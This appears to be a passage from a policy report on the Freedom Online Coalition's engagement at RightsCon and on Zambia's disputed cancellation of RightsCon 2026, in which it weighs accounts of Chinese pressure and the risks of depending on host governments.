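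That autumn, a US ambassador spoke to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 59 countries about safeguards for surveillance technology, in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023). The principles had reached a wider audience, though this isn't evidence that police forces or intelligence agencies had changed how they work.

### Taipei, 2025

At RightsCon in Taipei, Estonia held the first working meeting of its year as the coalition's chair. Governments and Advisory Network members simulated the UN negotiations to review the World Summit on the Information Society, which began in 2003 and set many of the terms for international debate on internet policy. Participants worked towards a possible outcome document and argued over digital sovereignty, human rights and the role of non-government groups. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Engagements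 at the 2025 Rightscon Summit* (2025) presents the exercise as training. It may well have prepared diplomats for the real talks, but there is no evidence that it changed any government's position in them.

The members also commented on draft principles for digital public infrastructure, which includes systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange. They heard about plans to consult other groups on the text. At a separate dialogue, people from the Asia-Pacific region raised undersea cables, disinformation and transnational repression, which is a state's pressure on its critics abroad.

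The summit's programme included two FOC sessions. At one, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Wikimedia Foundation presented a blueprint for healthier online information. At the other, on digital public infrastructure, speakers gave examples of identity schemes that had begun as voluntary and become compulsory. The FOC's summary cites Estonia as an example of best practice, which is less persuasive because Estonia chaired the coalition and had an official on the panel.

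### Who could take part, and what came of it

Registering for RightsCon gave people access to the FOC's sessions on the public programme, but not to its working meetings. In San José, for example, governments met for the first hour and a half with only Taiwan and the secretariat present, while the Advisory Network met separately. The two groups later met together for updates, a learning session and a roundtable. An activist outside the network could speak at a public session or join a consultation, but could not attend the meeting where governments discussed the coalition's rules.

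The timing of a session largely determined how much participants could influence a text. The censorship statement and the surveillance principles reached RightsCon too late for participants to change them much. The 2020 workshop on AI came early enough, as did a 2023 workshop on the risks that donors' practices create for the activists they fund. The 2023 workshop's organisers planned to use the discussion in the first negotiations on a set of donor principles, and the coalition consulted on those principles again in Taipei.

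The case of internet shutdowns is less certain. At a task force meeting in San José, participants noted that more than 70 elections were due in 2024 and suggested using them for advocacy. In October 2023 the coalition's 38 members condemned shutdowns during elections, as Scoop's *Before Critical Year For Democracy, 38 States Condemn Internet Shutdowns Amid Elections* reported. The summit discussion may have contributed to the statement, but the task force was already working on shutdowns. Access Now applauded the statement, but it was not an independent observer, because it chaired the task force with the UK and the Global Network Initiative.

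All these links connect a discussion to a document, or one document to another. None shows that a government restored a connection, repealed a law or stopped watching someone because of an FOC session at RightsCon. Some evidence of such results may be private, since diplomats often raise these cases quietly. New Zealand suggested in San José that the coalition assess the impact of its joint statements, and questioned whether they took too long to draft for urgent cases.

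### Criticism of the coalition's record

The FOC commissioned an early evaluation from Susan Morgan, a consultant and former director of the Global Network Initiative. *Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means* (Morgan 2016) drew on 30 interviews and a consultation with 14 other people. Morgan found strong support for keeping a coalition made up only of governments, but also complaints about unclear aims, little transparency, few tangible results and weak consequences for members that broke their commitments. Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 about American and British surveillance had made the weak consequences harder to ignore, since both countries were members. Morgan recommended periodic reviews of members and a way for outsiders to raise concerns about them.

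By the Toronto meeting in 2018, the coalition was completing a framework for reviewing and expelling members, and the Netherlands wanted it to be clearer how a review would start. Sixteen members answered a survey in 2021, and the suggestions still included a review of the whole membership. There is no evidence that the coalition has expelled a member. Advisory Network members also pointed out in San José that they had no formal say when a government applied to join, which is when the coalition has the most leverage over it.

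Members themselves criticised the coalition's caution. In its report on the 2021 consultations, the Freedom Online Coalition (2021) recorded complaints about low visibility, inactive members and the lack of a strategy for turning agreed language into action. Several governments also objected to the coalition's policy of not issuing statements about particular countries. That policy had changed by 2022, when members issued a joint statement on shutdowns in Iran and Canada, as chair, issued one on state-sponsored disinformation in Ukraine. The Netherlands later cited both as effective responses.

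Joint demarches made slower progress. Five years after proposing them in Toronto, the United States was still asking for views on them in San José. Advisory Network members supported them, but Estonia doubted that the receiving governments' diplomats could get instructions quickly enough, and Germany argued that public shaming would not change states' behaviour. Demarches were still only something to explore at the Freedom Online Coalition's *Friends of the Chair Monthly Meeting* (2023), held the next day.

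Adeboye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, argued at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum that wide consultation on statements made the FOC accountable, according to Digital Watch's *Leveraging the FOC at International Organizations* (2023), an automatically generated summary. That is a fair reply to complaints about secrecy in drafting, but consulting on a statement does not make members comply with it. Sherman conceded in her speech that "none of us are perfect", and the US spyware order was a better response than most because it restricted the US government itself.

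The US government later made the opposite complaint. When it left the coalition and 65 other organisations in January 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the groups "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", according to TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the coalition's texts, which create no legal duties.

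## Zambia stops RightsCon 2026, and the argument over depending on host governments

Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, was to host the first RightsCon in southern Africa from 5 to 8 May 2026. Zambia's government supported the plan until the last week of April, then announced a "postponement" that made the summit impossible. Access Now blames Chinese pressure over the attendance of a few Taiwanese activists, while Zambia denies acting under outside pressure.

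### Why Access Now chose Zambia

Access Now first chooses a region, usually one where RightsCon has not met recently. RightsCon told participants in January 2024 that staff then shortlist up to about five countries and visit at least the top two. Besides the criteria they had applied in Asia, such as visa rules and civic freedoms, staff compare travel costs, venues and the safety of marginalised groups. They treat elections as a risk because earlier summits had lost official support when governments changed. Participants advised them to avoid such uncertainty in 2026.

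Zambia was due to hold a general election on 13 August 2026, three months after the summit. Access was a much stronger point for the country, which mattered after the visa failure of 2023. People from 167 countries could enter without a visa, and others could use a standard electronic process. When RightsCon (2025) announced the choice in July 2025, it credited Zambia with "a stable political context and a consistent record on civic freedoms", though it also mentioned considerable human rights challenges. The praise was generous, since parliament had passed two much-criticised laws on cybersecurity and cybercrime that April. Human Rights Watch (2026) later reported that the authorities had used them to arrest political opponents.

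The preparations went well. According to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), its staff made three site visits to Zambia, the first in 2024. They signed a public memorandum with the Ministry of Technology and Science, their main government partner, and received a signed official invitation for participants who needed visas. They also worked with the tourism and information ministries and the immigration department, and say that no official raised concerns about any visa applicant. On 3 March 2026 the technology ministry told the organisers that the summit fitted Zambia's development agenda, and on 26 April the government endorsed it in a press release.

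### From 27 April to 1 May

On Monday 27 April, shortly before Nikki Gladstone, RightsCon's director, flew to Lusaka, an official at the technology ministry phoned to tell her that Chinese diplomats were pressing the government because Taiwanese civil society participants planned to attend in person. Gladstone told Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia*, that she had still expected to resolve the problem, since the two sides had talked openly about possible difficulties with the summit. After she landed, she heard that immigration officers were telling arriving participants that RightsCon was off.

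On Tuesday, a public holiday, a senior ministry official phoned informally to say the summit would be cancelled or postponed, but could not clearly explain who had decided this or why. He asked for the programme and the participant list. Access Now sent public information that it says the ministry already had. At 9:33 that evening, state-owned media announced the postponement, and the organisers learned of it from the news. Felix Mutati, the technology minister, said some speakers and participants still needed "administrative and security clearances", according to Lusaka Times' *Government postpones RightsCon 2026 Lusaka summit* (2026). He called the delay procedural and promised a new date.

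On Wednesday the ministry invited the organisers to an 11:30 meeting, then delayed it and never held it. They went anyway and delivered a letter by hand. The information ministry then publicly confirmed the postponement, and a few hours later the technology ministry sent its first official letter, over WhatsApp. The technology ministry wanted "comprehensive disclosure" of the summit's themes to ensure that they aligned with Zambia's "national values". Later that day, as the Global Forum for Media Development recorded, Access Now announced that RightsCon would not go ahead in Zambia or online.

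Access Now gave its full account on Friday 1 May. It said it had learned informally, from "multiple sources", that in return for lifting the postponement the government wanted the organisers to moderate certain topics and exclude "communities at risk", including the Taiwanese participants, in person and online. Access Now called this a red line and refused. Its co-executive director, Alejandro Mayoral Baños, told Hendrix that the organisers had learned of the conditions "a little bit later", partly through diplomatic missions. It is therefore unclear whether they knew the terms before they announced on Wednesday that the summit was off.

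Access Now had expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, about 3,700 in total. Some accounts, including those of Lusaka Times, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and RightsCon itself in July, put the total at more than 5,000. That figure probably comes from the forecast in Access Now's 2025 sponsor pack, and the RightsCon programme page used it before the event. The lower figure is the better measure of how many people were affected because it is more specific and dates from the week of the cancellation.

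In a survey by RightsCon (2026), 53% of the 1,408 respondents reported a financial loss, most commonly between $1,000 and $5,000, though people who had lost money may have been more likely to answer. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had booked the same venue as RightsCon for its World Press Freedom Day conference. It moved most of the conference online but kept one event in Lusaka.

### What the evidence says about China's role

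Zambia's explanation changed over the following month. *RightsCon* (Heard, 2026), a report for the South African outlet Daily Maverick, quoted written answers from Thabo Kawana, the top civil servant at the information ministry. At the end of May, he conceded that "diplomatic sensitivities that emerged shortly before the event" had played a part, alongside national values and policy priorities. But he called claims of external pressure "mischaracterisations" and said that Zambia was a sovereign, non-aligned state. The government had hinted at a diplomatic problem from the start. Its announcement of 28 April mentioned "diplomatic protocols", according to *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

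The other official reasons are less convincing. If a few speakers lacked security clearance, the government could have refused them entry and let the summit continue. Officials also had months beforehand to ask about its themes.

Access Now's best evidence of Chinese pressure is the phone call to Gladstone from an official it has not named. The evidence for the conditions is second-hand. Gladstone said in Focus Taiwan's *Excluding Taiwanese, moderating China content 'a red line'* (2026) that people who had spoken directly with Zambian officials told her about pressure to tone down sessions that conflicted with Beijing's "one China" policy. Access Now has not published a document setting out such a demand.

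Other reports also relied on unnamed people. *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires ‘Full Alignment’ With 'National Values'* (Hendrix, 2026) says that the Zambian news site News Diggers cited "well-placed sources" who said the government had stopped the summit because Taiwanese delegates might criticise China in a venue that China had paid for. An activist on the organising committee told Human Rights Watch that China had complained about the Taiwanese, but the group could not verify this independently. The activist may simply have known about the call to Gladstone. The organisers were also the source for NDTV (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED and quoted Access Now's Arzu Geybulla as saying that they had never before faced such "blatant pressure" from China.

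China is not known to have publicly answered the accusation. Its embassy in Lusaka did not reply to Human Rights Watch or Taiwan's Central News Agency in the first days, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters (Satter, 2026).

There is also circumstantial evidence. AP's *Rights summit in Zambia is canceled after Chinese pressure* (2026) attributed the claim of Chinese pressure to Access Now, but also described a similar dispute a week earlier. Taiwan said that China had pushed Madagascar, Mauritius and Seychelles to close their airspace to President Lai Ching-te, who was trying to fly to Eswatini. China's foreign ministry praised the three countries. China also has considerable leverage over Zambia. China is Zambia's largest official creditor, owed $5.7 billion, and gave $30 million for the conference centre, according to Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese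 Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision*. A Chinese state company had agreed that April to invest $1.5 billion in Zambian electricity. This leverage explains why Zambia might give in to a Chinese demand, but it is not evidence that China made one.

Some observers doubt the organisers' account. Lingua Sinica's *China's Long Arm in Lusaka* quotes Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, who wrote that rights groups had blamed China "despite providing no evidence". Olander overstates his case, because Gladstone's account of the call is evidence, even if outsiders cannot check it.

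The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa told Heard that Chinese pressure was an "excuse" and that domestic politics had driven the decision. Parliament, next door to the summit venue, was considering at least 70 bills, several of them repressive in his view. The presence of thousands of human rights activists shortly before an election would have embarrassed the government.

Domestic politics does not explain the timing very well. The government knew about the election when it endorsed the summit on 26 April, and its position changed within a day or two. Domestic politics may help explain why the reported conditions covered more than Taiwan. The Zambian lawyer Linda Kasonde said that the government also seemed to object to speakers who advocated for sexual minorities (Pongweni, 2026, *Zambia cancels world’s largest digital rights conference after pressure from Chinese government*). But Gbenga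 Sesan, who heads Paradigm Initiative, pointed out that Zambia had supported another digital rights conference in 2025 that included such sessions. Most likely, Chinese pressure prompted the decision, and the government's own wish to avoid scrutiny made it easier to comply. The Open Culture Foundation, Access Now's former partner in Taipei, estimated that only about five Taiwanese people had planned to attend.

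Human rights groups also disagree over what to call the episode. Amnesty International (2026) described it as transnational repression by China. Freedom House's *Canceling RightsCon is not Transnational Repression* (2026) argued that China had not threatened mainland dissidents or diaspora groups such as Uyghurs, or stopped them travelling, and preferred the term "malign foreign influence". The disagreement is partly over whether "transnational repression" covers Taiwanese activists, whom China claims as its citizens but does not govern.

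### How other governments responded

Access Now asked embassies in Lusaka for help, including the US embassy, whose ambassador was leaving that week. Gladstone said that the US embassy was responsive and explained the local context, but that she did not know what it had told the Zambian government. She worked more closely with other embassies. On Tuesday diplomats and informal contacts were telling Mayoral Baños that the problem would be resolved, so the diplomats' governments either misjudged Zambia's position or had too little influence to change it.

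Taiwan was the most outspoken in public. Its foreign ministry condemned transnational repression by Beijing, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The Media Freedom Coalition, a group of governments that promotes press freedom, issued a statement on 1 May. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) backed calls for the EU and its member states to tell Zambia that the decision was deeply alarming. In *Censored in Lusaka*, Heard (2026) noted the apparent silence of the African Union and the Southern African Development Community.

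The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) responded through its chair, Switzerland, on 30 April, according to a list of reactions compiled by RightsCon (2026). In the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Chair Statement on RightsCon Cancellation* (2026), Switzerland regretted the loss of "a landmark gathering on the African continent" and acknowledged the costs to people who had already booked travel. It called the decision a "de facto cancellation", rejecting Zambia's claim that the summit had been postponed. Switzerland did not say who had cancelled the summit. It mentioned Zambia only as the location and left out China, Taiwan and the demand for alignment with "national values".

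Switzerland did not mention China in the text, partly because Access Now made its accusation public a day later. It also did not criticize Zambia, although Zambian ministers had already announced the decision themselves. Switzerland may have wanted to protect private talks or to stay close to what other FOC members would accept. Even so, it did not defend the right of all participants to attend, although Taiwan's government is an observer in the coalition.

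Switzerland called on "all governments and international organisations" to protect open spaces for debate on digital rights. It did not ask Zambia to explain or reverse its decision. Heard counted the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) among the groups that had condemned Zambia's intervention, but nothing in the statement is that strong. The opening sentence expresses regret in the coalition's name, but Switzerland made the appeal as chair and was the only signatory. The only practical decision in the statement was to move the FOC's Strategy and Coordination Meeting, planned as a hybrid event beside RightsCon, fully online on 4 and 5 May.

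The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wanted the coalition to do more, and urged a member state to support another venue that activists from the Global South could afford and reach, even if this made powerful enemies. Mayoral Baños made a similar point when he told Hendrix that "it's not just about statements" any more.

### Whether to depend on host governments

Access Now wrote on 1 May that it still considers open local officials "among our most essential partners". Thousands of people could hardly get visas and meet safely without them. Gladstone said the organisers had learned to secure a public agreement with a ministry, hold press conferences and work with a local partner, which in Lusaka was the digital rights group Bloggers of Zambia. They did all of this, and although the agreements helped with planning, the organisers still had "really little power to reverse this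 decision".

The Global Network Initiative would put more weight on a host's record. In *GNI Condemns the Postponement of RightsCon 2026 by the Zambian Government* (2026), it recalled its earlier warnings about holding events in countries with documented histories of human rights violations. Human Rights Watch likewise wanted such events held where governments openly embrace debate on human rights, and cited the UN's 2024 Internet Governance Forum in Saudi Arabia, where fear of surveillance and reprisals discouraged activists from taking part.

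A stricter test might have ruled out Zambia, where journalists faced repeated arrests and the authorities restricted opposition rallies. But Just Security noted that Access Now had chosen the country in 2024, when its democracy appeared healthier. A host's human rights record can worsen before the event opens. It also misses other risks, such as the failure of the visa scheme in Costa Rica, an FOC member, in 2023. And it doesn't measure how much a government depends on China. Angola, Ethiopia and Kenya all owe China more than Zambia does, so a rule against hosts with large Chinese debts would exclude much of Africa.

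Avoiding these countries would also shut out many of the activists who live there. Gladstone told Hendrix that some hosts are inaccessible to people who need visas, while others "may be more amenable to external pressures". Many Zambians told Mayoral Baños that Lusaka would have been their first RightsCon. One survey respondent wrote that the setback should not deter future attempts to meet in Africa, but asked for a better understanding of informal power in host countries. Local activists also take a risk, because they remain after the visitors leave. The NYU centre warned that Zambians who had helped organise the summit were now in "an extremely vulnerable position".

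Anja Kovacs, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, asked critics to consider the choices Zambia faced. She speculated that the government found it easier to lose a conference attended mostly by foreigners than to lose money it needed to improve people's lives. Her colleague Dianna English noted that the closure of USAID had made Chinese investment more influential. Their comments suggest that a host's promises would be more reliable if it had other sources of support, though the pressure on Zambia does not justify excluding participants. Freedom House called on democracies to offer host countries closer diplomatic ties, trade, investment and humanitarian aid. Such support could take years to arrange, and RightsCon usually needs a new host every year.

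Just Security suggested penalizing cancellation with sustained condemnation and the withdrawal of other international events. This might deter other governments, though some of the harm would fall on Zambian hotels, workers and activists.

Another option is to rely less on any single host. Participants in the survey suggested a permanent location, a large summit every two years with smaller regional ones in between, or several regional hubs at once. A permanent location would make planning easier, but would leave the same people facing visa barriers each time. Hubs seem to offer better protection against a hostile government, since one cancellation would not stop the others. But they would mean fewer of the chance meetings between people from different continents that many participants value.

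In the survey, only 6% considered attending online the most important option, while 47% chose attending in person and 47% valued both equally. An online programme can still be a useful backup. Access Now said it could not move its more than 550 sessions online within days, so a smaller programme would have to be ready beforehand. It would also need to be independent of the host, because the conditions reported in Lusaka covered online participants too.

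### The online summit and plans for 2027

Access Now scheduled an online replacement, the RightsCon Continues Summit, for 22 September 2026, with no host government controlling entry. RightsCon (2026) advertised more than 50 sessions, roughly a tenth of the number planned for Lusaka, and said participants could pay what they were able to, including nothing. The organisers drew on the Lusaka programme and chose resilience, adaptation and movement building as the common theme. They also planned to hold activities at partners' events later in the year and help members of the community attend them.

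The survey referred to "the next RightsCon in 2027", but Access Now has not publicly named a host for it. Kawana said in May that the Zambian government remained open to working with RightsCon, under conditions that "align with Zambia's national interests".
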